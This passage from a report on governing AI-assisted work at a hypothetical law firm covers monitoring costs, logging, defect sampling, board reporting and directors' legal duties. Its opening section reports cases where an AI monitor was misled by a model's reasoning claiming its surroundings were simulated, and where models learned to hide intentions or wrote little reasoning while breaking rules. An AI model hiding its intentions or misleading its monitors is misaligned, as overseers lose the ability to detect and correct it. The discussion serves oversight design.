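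In the later reading, the monitor missed the most serious incident because the model's reasoning kept describing its surroundings as simulated, and the monitor accepted this. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. But without the reasoning, it would have missed the third incident, because the actions alone raised no flags. It therefore makes sense to run the monitor twice, once with the model's reasoning and once without. For a firm with 2,000 matters, the second pass would cost very little.

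A model's reasoning may also become less informative. In work with much older models, OpenAI found that one model could effectively detect misbehaviour by reading another's reasoning. It also found that if developers train a model directly on how its reasoning looks, the model can learn to hide its intentions and carry on misbehaving. Help Net Security reports that in AISI's cybersecurity tests, some models wrote hardly any reasoning for the steps at which they broke the rules. A firm that builds its reader around actions and source documents will depend less on whether reasoning stays informative.

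The monitor that read the transcripts was itself a Claude model, and Anthropic's test doesn't show whether another company's model would have been more sceptical. If a firm uses the same model as agent and monitor, the two may share blind spots, and the firm would discover them only if a person read some of the files the monitor had cleared. The firm needs a person to do this anyway to correct the monitor's count.

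Anthropic's newest live monitors reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents, but Anthropic built them afterwards. A law firm's reader will improve in the same way. Once a reviewer has found the old liability clause, the firm can have the reader search every draft for it, and it shouldn't go out again. But somebody has to notice each new kind of error first, and the test results are a poor guide to how often a reader would.

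Full coverage is also less common than it sounds. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the technology blog rud.is about the company's report, monitors read everything in one category of internal agent traffic, but only 25% of the more consequential actions by common coding agents, 0.2% of other traffic in which models used tools, and about 0.02% of the rest. After a second stage removed false positives, researchers read about 50 cases a week. If ten harmful conversations had occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2%, the chance of monitoring at least one would have been 2%. For its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts, after the fact. It has since extended monitoring to nearly all of its internal agents.

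A firm with 2,000 matters a quarter can afford to have software read them all, but it still has to make sure the log is complete. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, meant only for internal use, that stopped the system from blocking dangerous biological content and from recording flags, so anyone who checked the list of flags would have seen nothing wrong. Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it could later have a model reread every message people had sent in the period. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high-risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams.

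A firm should keep the raw log as well as the list of alarms. It can also run a fictional matter with a known defect through the system every week. If no flag appears, either the log or the reader has stopped working.

### What each control costs

The comparison below assumes that 100 of the firm's 2,000 matters are defective and that a full review takes 90 minutes. It also assumes that the automated reader performs as in the first row of the false-alarm table, and that solicitors recognise 70% of the defects in the files they read, whether or not the automated reader flagged them. None of these figures comes from a real firm.

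| Control | Errors caught, out of 100 | Delay | Staff hours a quarter | Confidentiality and storage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logging alone | None, until somebody asks a question | Until a complaint, possibly years | A few, for upkeep | A second copy of every client's papers, which the firm must protect |
| Logging with an automated reader | About 56, mostly of kinds the reader can recognise | A day or so | 58 | As above, and the reader's vendor may receive the papers too |
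| Logging with a dip sample of 50 | Fewer than two if the errors are isolated. If they share a cause, an 83% chance of a finding that leads to all 100 | Between three weeks and four months | 75 | As for logging alone, and an extra solicitor reads 50 files |
| Full pre-release review | About 70 | None, but every document has to wait for its reviewer | 3,000 | Needs no log, but an extra solicitor reads every file |

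Full review takes 3,000 hours a quarter, the work of nearly seven full-time solicitors. If a solicitor's time costs the firm £100 an hour, full review costs £300,000 a quarter, or £150 per matter. The dip sample costs £7,500 a quarter, or £3.75 per matter.

A solicitor reads for about 43 hours for each isolated error she catches, however many files she reads, because a randomly chosen file is as likely to contain one as any other. The dip sample takes less time in total but catches proportionally fewer of these errors. If the errors share a cause, the dip sample takes less than an hour per error on average, and the automated reader takes about an hour for the errors it can recognise.

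Full review costs less if the firm limits it to risky matters. In the earlier example, the agent itself sent documents to clients in 200 matters, and 10% of those were defective. Reviewing all 200 before release would take 300 hours and catch about 14 errors, at roughly 21 hours each. Whether catching an error is worth £2,100 depends on what the error would cost. That price would be low for an error in a liability clause in a large supply contract but hard to justify for a misspelt address.

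The 90 minutes is also an assumption, and it matters more than any other figure here. The Stanford students, using a checklist and no AI, found 77% of the defects in at most ten minutes per file. At ten minutes each, the law firm would need 333 hours to check all 2,000 matters before release. The check would have to be as narrow as the students'. It could cover the recipient, the parties' names, the deadlines and whether each quotation appears in its source, leaving the quality of the advice to the slower cold review.

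Running the automated reader would cost little. AI companies charge by the *token*, a piece of text a little shorter than a word. If a matter's log and documents come to 100,000 tokens and the price is £4 per million, reading every matter once costs £800 a quarter, and reading them twice costs £1,600. These prices are also assumptions, but actual prices would have to be far higher for the software to cost as much as the solicitors who check its flags.

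Setting up the system is harder to price. Mushahwar and Wagner think a full set of monitoring and governance tools is too expensive for mid-sized firms to buy all at once. They suggest first listing the AI tools in use, who uses them and the data involved, which takes only staff time, and then checking what the firm's existing software can already record. This order suits small firms, since the paperwork burden on them was a main complaint in the RICS consultation.

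Follow-up can easily take longer than the review. If the dip sample leads to 100 contracts with the old clause and each takes two hours to correct, the firm needs 200 hours, nearly three times the 75 it spent reading the sample. Some clients may also want compensation. Finding the affected work can itself take a long time when the log contains nothing to search for. Butler Snow's outside lawyers had to check more than 2,400 citations, which at three minutes each comes to about 120 hours. A firm that budgets only for the reading will be short of staff when the review finds something.

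Storing a complete log costs little, but securing it is expensive. The log puts every client's confidential papers in one place, where a hacker could steal them all and an opponent in a lawsuit might ask to see them. The firm also has to restrict access in line with its internal barriers, so that a solicitor acting for the retailer can't open the log of the wholesaler's matter. Data protection law limits how long a firm may keep personal information.

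A firm could reduce the risk by splitting the log. It could keep an index for many years, listing the matter number, the versions of the model and sources, and the approvals, and delete the prompts and drafts when it destroys the client's file. The index would be enough to find every contract with a particular clause, but not to work out why an agent had left something out of a letter. The firm should therefore keep the full record for longer wherever a client has complained or a review has found a serious defect.

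## What boards are told and what they do with it

The hypothetical law firm needs its directors to approve the 200 hours for correcting the old clause in 100 contracts. But a board can receive and discuss a report every quarter without changing anything.

### From a number to an action

In the wholesaler's case, the reviewer opened the file on 21 April and the directors met on 19 May. If the directors read the line about an outdated precedent, ask whether someone is dealing with it, are told yes, and move on to revenue, the report leads to nothing the staff wouldn't have done anyway.

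To get more out of what they are told, directors have to decide in advance which results require action and name a person who has the authority to act and must do so. At a later meeting, they have to check that this person acted. For example, the firm could adopt a rule that if a review traces a serious defect to the precedent bank, the head of the commercial team must cut off the agent's access to the bank within two days.

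Under that rule, the agent would lose access by 23 April. Waiting for the board would let the agent handle about 570 more matters before 19 May. With the old clause in 5% of them, nearly 30 more clients would get a bad contract. The threshold should therefore trigger action before the board meets, leaving the directors mainly with the job of checking.

When they meet again in August, they should ask for more than an assurance that the bank is clean and the staff have had training. A search of the log should find no entries after 23 April with the old version number. CPIA, a British audit think tank, similarly wants audit firms to show that their actions improved the audits, not just that they introduced new guidance, training or controls.

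### Directors' legal duty to stay informed

The best-known law on this comes from Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. In *Caremark* (1996), Delaware's Court of Chancery held that directors can be personally liable for failing to oversee their company. Under later decisions, directors breach this duty if they fail to set up any system for getting information to the board, or if they have one and knowingly ignore its warnings.

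For years, shareholders almost never got far with such claims. An exception was *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a Delaware Supreme Court case about the ice cream maker Blue Bell. In 2015 a listeria outbreak forced the company to recall all its products, stop production at every plant and lay off over a third of its workers. The shareholder who sued alleged that the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about food safety. The company had to comply with food safety regulations, and managers reported to the board on general operations, but the court didn't accept these as a substitute. The law firm Skadden (2019) explains that directors have great discretion over the design of a monitoring system, but they must "make a good faith effort — i.e., try" to have a reasonable one at board level.

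Boeing's shareholders made a similar claim after two fatal crashes of the 737 MAX. They alleged that the board had no reporting system for aircraft safety and ignored a warning sign. The Court of Chancery let the main claims proceed because a majority of the directors faced a substantial likelihood of liability, as JD Supra reports, and the case settled for $237.5 million. In both cases the court decided only whether the claims could proceed, not whether the allegations were true.

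Neither case involved AI. The argument for extending them to it is that food safety was central to a company that made only ice cream, and the accuracy of an agent's work may be just as central to a company that sells little besides that work. Even if a court agreed, the standard is low. A board would probably meet it by receiving a one-page report on AI errors each quarter and spending ten minutes on it. *Caremark* therefore gives directors a strong reason to have a report, but much less reason to make sure it is good.

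Some directors have begun to use AI to summarize their board papers, and the duty may also cover that software. Goodwin's *Governing the Board’s Own Use of AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing, argues that such a tool becomes part of the board's information system and needs the controls that directors expect of management's systems. The concern is practical as well as legal, because a summary of a board paper can omit a serious defect, just as the summary of the café owner's lease omitted the roof.

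The UK Corporate Governance Code is more specific about controls. Provision 29 requires the board to monitor the company's risk management and internal controls and review their effectiveness at least once a year. For financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2026, the board must also declare in the annual report whether the company's *material controls* were effective on the balance sheet date, and describe any that weren't. The first declarations will appear in 2027.

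A firm's review of AI-assisted work could be a material control, but the company decides whether it is. According to the FRC's *Provision 29 Mythbuster*, most companies seem to have identified between 30 and 50 material controls, and they don't have to list them or describe how they tested them. The Code doesn't require outside assurance. The FRC's *Mythbuster* (2026) on auditors' responsibilities explains that the external auditor's opinion on the accounts doesn't cover the declaration either.

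The choice of date matters too. Suppose a listed consultancy stops reviewing its AI-assisted reports in March because the reviewer has left, and starts again in September. The control is working on 31 December, so the board can declare it effective as of that date and needn't mention the gap unless it has become public. That may be reasonable for investors, who mostly want to know about the company's current condition, but a client who received a bad report in June wouldn't learn from the declaration that reviews had stopped.

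Many of the firms that need these controls most are outside both sets of rules. *Caremark* concerns directors of Delaware corporations. According to PwC, the Code covers companies in two London listing categories, commercial companies and closed-ended investment funds. Even these companies may depart from a provision if they explain why. CPIA's *Provision 29 and non legislative progress towards audit and corporate governance reform* (2026) warns that this could lead to uneven take-up, and that large private companies may not follow the new requirements at all.

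Most big law and accountancy firms are partnerships. If the invented law firm is one, neither Delaware's courts nor the Code requires its managing partners to receive a report on AI errors. Audit partnerships, however, must follow ISQM 1, which requires that the firm's leaders be told the results of monitoring. Law firms must follow the SRA's supervision rules, and the directors of those that are companies also owe a general duty of care. In a partnership, the people who receive the report often also own the firm, introduced the agent and supervise the work, so there may be nobody whose job is to question the figures.

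### Boards that mention AI

Public reports contain plenty of evidence that boards discuss AI. The FRC's *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026) covers the annual reports of 100 companies. According to Macfarlanes' *Corporate Law Update* (2026), the regulator picked them at random from those that follow the Code. AI came up in 95 of the reports, up from 86 the year before, and 68 companies considered it somewhere in their risk frameworks. Because the sample was random, the share of all companies following the Code that did so is probably between about 58% and 77%.

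These counts don't show how many boards regularly receive figures on AI errors, or which figures they receive. A company can be counted among the 68 for noting in its cyber risk section that criminals now use AI, an example given in Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Corporate Reporting* (2026). It could write that without knowing anything about the quality of its own AI-assisted work.

The FRC also found that reports too often stopped at what the board had reviewed, discussed or decided, without explaining what changed as a result. Macfarlanes adds that companies often present the decision as the outcome. If a board decides to approve an AI policy, the outcome might be that fewer clients receive letters with missing obligations. The board would need to have measured this to report it.

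Boards may know more than they publish, because companies don't want to publicise their error rates. The preparations for Provision 29 are mildly encouraging. Of the 100 companies, 92 reported some preparation, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that a number had already disclosed weaknesses in their controls. A more informative survey would collect, in confidence, each company's last four board papers on AI and count how many included an error rate, its sample size and an action that followed.

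### Six audit firms that counted users

Audit firms ought to be best placed to produce such figures, because they already grade finished work. The *Thematic Review* (2025) by their regulator, the FRC, examined how the six largest firms in Britain (BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC) approve and monitor "automated tools and techniques", meaning any technology that auditors use to assess risks or gather evidence. Some of these tools used machine learning, for example to pick unusual transactions out of a full year's records. The definition excluded generative AI because the firms then used it only for things like chatbots that assist staff.

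Before releasing a tool, all six firms tested whether it worked as intended and produced reliable output, though not all had written policies for this. Two had each tool's owner confirm every year that nothing important had changed, and one required a new approval at least every three years.

After release, the firms generally monitored only their more widely used tools, to find out how many audit teams were using them, typically so that they could manage licences. None formally measured how the tools affected audit quality. The firms told the FRC that they wanted to develop this, and that investigations into what had gone wrong on an audit would sometimes identify that a tool had been used. They also didn't generally check that teams were using only approved, current tools, and relied on blocking unauthorised downloads instead.

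One firm reported tool usage against targets. Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI’s impact on audit quality* implies that this firm had indicators of the tools' contribution to quality, but the FRC describes only usage targets. If the firm's board saw the usage figures, it could tell whether auditors had adopted a tool but not whether their audits had improved.

This probably happens because software licences are priced per user, so finance needs the number of users, and the software produces it automatically. Measuring quality requires skilled people to reread files.

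The review was published in June 2025, but the FRC sent its questions in April 2024 and met the firms that summer. It relied mostly on their answers and documents, and looked at only a small sample of tools. So the review is good evidence that the largest firms had no formal measure of quality in 2024, but weak evidence about what they do now. It also isn't evidence that the tools made audits worse.

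KPMG's head of audit quality in Britain, Emily Jefferis, told Accountancy Age that assessing AI's impact on audit quality is "a subjective matter". She said KPMG carefully monitored the adoption of its tools and was close to its aim of giving every auditor AI on every engagement.

Jefferis has a point. Experienced reviewers disagree about the same file, as METR's software maintainers did, and teams that choose a new tool may differ from those that don't. Once every auditor uses AI, there is also no comparison group. But a firm can address much of the subjectivity by having two people grade each file separately. Audit firms already use graded reviews to judge their partners, so it would be odd to call the same grades too subjective for judging software.

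KPMG has since run an experiment that could provide a comparison. According to The Irish Times' *AI asked ‘better questions’ than KPMG accountants in pilot audit of effectiveness* (2026), KPMG used more than 100 AI agents to audit a FTSE 250 company alongside the ordinary audit by its accountants. Cath Burnet, KPMG's head of audit in Britain, said the AI went much deeper in several cases and sometimes asked better questions. In one area, a person had to step in after an agent failed to match a set of regulations to the company's documents. The experiment covered only one audit, and KPMG, which hopes to sell the service, judged the result itself.

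KPMG plans to extend the project to up to 20 larger audits, which would be enough for a simple test. An outside panel could read the two sets of conclusions for each company without knowing which came from the agents. If the panel preferred the agents' work in 15 of 20 cases, that would be unlikely to happen by chance. The panel should also count what each side missed, because better questions in one area don't make up for a material error in another.

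The evidence on generative AI should improve. In July 2026 the FRC announced a review of how the largest firms govern, control and monitor generative AI in audits, but it had apparently not published the results by early December. International guidance is coming more slowly. The first of four guides on AI tools appeared in November 2026, according to Grant Thornton Malta's *AI And Technology In Audit* (2026), and the last, on monitoring tools after release, should follow in 2027.

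### A one-page report for the invented firm

The invented law firm's directors need a page they can read in five minutes that measures the work rather than how many people use the agent. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) reports that the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms in Britain, gives monitoring live outcomes as an example of good practice with AI. The page below is for the meeting on 19 May, and all its figures are invented. The ranges are 95% intervals, calculated by an exact method because the counts are small.

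| Measure | Last quarter | This quarter | When someone must act | Who |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI-assisted matters in the sampling frame | 1,900 | 2,000, plus one unlisted matter found in a check of ten "AI-free" files | Any unlisted use | Head of IT |
| Files reviewed | 50 of 50 planned | 50 of 50 planned | Any shortfall | Head of quality |
| Files with a serious defect | 2 (4%, range 0.5% to 14%) | 4 (8%, range 2% to 19%) | Five or more, or any defect likely to recur | Managing partner |
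| Overdue corrections | 0 | 1, by nine days | Any | The client's partner |
| Look-backs | None | 1 open: 100 contracts found, 62 corrected | Any still open after 60 days | Head of the commercial team |
| Serious errors that outsiders found first | 1 | 2 | Any | Head of compliance |

Most directors would look first at the third row, where the number of sampled files with serious defects doubled from two last quarter to four this quarter. This doesn't prove that the work has got worse. If the true rate hadn't changed, chance alone would split six defective files at least this unevenly about 68% of the time. With two defective files last quarter, chance would become an unlikely explanation only if there were about ten this quarter.

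By the same reasoning, a fall from four to two next quarter wouldn't prove that new training had worked. Directors who react to every change will spend their meetings discussing random variation, and managers will learn to have an explanation ready. It's better to combine the quarters if the agent hasn't changed much. Together they would show six defects in 100 files, a rate of 6% with a range of about 2% to 13%.

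The threshold of five keeps false alarms rare but can miss real declines. If reviewers normally find serious defects in 4% of files, a quarter with five or more such files will occur by chance about once in five years. If the rate doubles to 8%, the chance of reaching the threshold in any one quarter is only 37%, and if it triples to 12%, the chance is 73%. A lower threshold would catch more real declines but raise more false alarms. The directors should set the threshold themselves, since the choice depends on how much harm they're willing to accept while they wait for better evidence.

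The old liability clause requires action anyway, because a single defect that's likely to recur is enough to justify it. Directors should spend more time on the 38 contracts still uncorrected than on the difference between 4% and 8%.

The first row could be the most serious finding. One unlisted matter among ten files is consistent with hidden AI use in anywhere from almost none to about 45% of the supposedly AI-free matters. The directors can't conclude much from that, except that they should pay for a larger check. Until they have one, the defect rate in the third row applies only to the matters the firm knows about.

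The last row is a rough check on the reviewers. If clients, opponents and judges keep finding serious errors while the reviews find none, the reviewers are probably missing things or the affected matters aren't on the list. The count also lags, because a client may notice a mistake years after the firm made it. So the page should give the date of the original work for each error. Otherwise the directors may blame this year's agent for a mistake made by one the firm has already replaced.

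### How accurate figures can mislead

A page can be accurate in every figure and still give the wrong impression, for example by reporting only an average. In an earlier example, the agent itself sent documents in 200 of the 2,000 matters, and 10% of these were defective, compared with 0.5% of the rest. The firm's overall rate is then 1.45%. If it takes on another 1,800 routine matters and nothing else changes, the overall rate falls to 1%. The board would see the defect rate fall by almost a third, although no client's work had become any safer. Reporting the risky matters on a separate line would prevent this.

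Targets cause more trouble because they change what people do. Suppose the directors announce that serious defects must stay below 4% and tie the partners' bonuses to it. Partners can meet the target by improving the work, but it is much quicker to persuade the reviewer to reclassify serious defects as minor, or to keep difficult matters out of the agent's official log. A target for corrections has a similar weakness, since "corrected" might mean that the client has signed an amended contract or only that someone has sent an email about it.

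The board should still set thresholds, but reaching one should lead to an investigation or a restriction on the agent rather than a penalty for whoever reported the number. If the firm tests its reviewers with old files that have known defects, the page should include how many of those defects they caught, so directors can judge whether to believe a fall in the defect rate.

Managers can also shape the report without lying or acting in bad faith. They decide which tools count as AI, when the quarter's figures close, what "serious" means and which chart goes at the top. At many firms, the person who compiles the report works for the person who championed the agent. A manager who has spent a year introducing a tool will naturally give an ambiguous defect the milder grade.

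Even a well-built set of indicators can be only loosely connected to the work. Some audit firms combine operational figures and indicators of culture, such as staff surveys, in one dashboard. The FRC considers this good practice, but found that firms differed in how explicitly they linked their monitoring of culture to audit quality.

### Getting past the summary

The cheapest remedy is to let the reviewer speak directly to the board. She could meet one director for half an hour each quarter, without the managers whose work she reviews, and no one should be able to dismiss her or change her pay without that director's agreement. In a partnership, the director's role could go to a partner from an unrelated department or, better, to an outsider whom the firm pays for a few days a year. Otherwise the first person embarrassed by bad news can keep it from the board, as happened in *Cork v Smith*.

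The directors should also read some of the cases. A reviewer might write this about the café owner:

> The letter didn't mention that the tenant must repair the roof. The solicitor approved it four minutes after the agent finished summarising the 60-page lease. The client has signed.

Two layers of management could easily turn this into "one lease letter needed additional detail, and the client has been informed" before it reaches the board. Both versions are true, but only the original would lead a director to ask how anyone could check a 60-page lease in four minutes, and whether other solicitors approve letters that quickly.

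The board should receive summaries in the reviewer's own words, without the client's name and unedited by management. Four serious defects would take up about a page. Directors shouldn't have an AI tool condense these summaries, since a shorter version often leaves out the most revealing detail. Vivid cases can make a rare mistake seem common, so they should accompany the counts, not replace them. The reviewer could also add one file chosen at random from those without findings, to show directors what ordinary work looks like.

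Internal audit, the department that checks a company's own controls, can test whether the page is right. For the invented firm, it could regrade the four files with serious defects and ten of the others, without seeing the first reviewer's grades. At 90 minutes a file, that would take 21 hours. Ten files chosen at random from all 50 would be a poor test of the grading, because on average they'd include fewer than one of the four with serious defects. Internal audit should also trace some figures to their source, for example by opening ten of the 62 "corrected" contracts to see whether both parties have signed the amendment.

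Internal audit's review works as a check only if internal audit answers to the board. If it reports to the managing partner who introduced the AI agent, the review isn't independent. Smaller firms rarely have an internal audit department, but they could pay an outside practitioner for two or three days a year or exchange reviewers with a similar firm, as long as they protect client confidentiality.

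### Reports to the boards of AI developers

Companies that build AI models have a similar problem, because the managers who oversee safety tests usually also want to release the model. Their published safety policies give directors a formal role. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal group advises management on whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. A board committee oversees management's decisions and can ask for reports, and the board can reverse a decision. As of May 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a designated officer to regularly update the board on substantial breaches of the policy and on overall trends. Staff could report suspected breaches anonymously, and the policy called for a way to take complaints about the officer to the directors.

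The last of these is the direct line that the invented firm's reviewer needs, and the power to reverse a decision goes further than anything in Provision 29. But these documents set out what directors may do and should receive. Like the annual reports in the FRC's sample, they aren't evidence that a board has ever changed a decision because of a report.

Outside auditors may soon give boards more information. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed with the White House to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the first auditors may start work before those standards are settled. The commitments are voluntary. Their value to directors will depend largely on whether the auditors can report bad findings directly to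 the board or must go through the managers who hired them.
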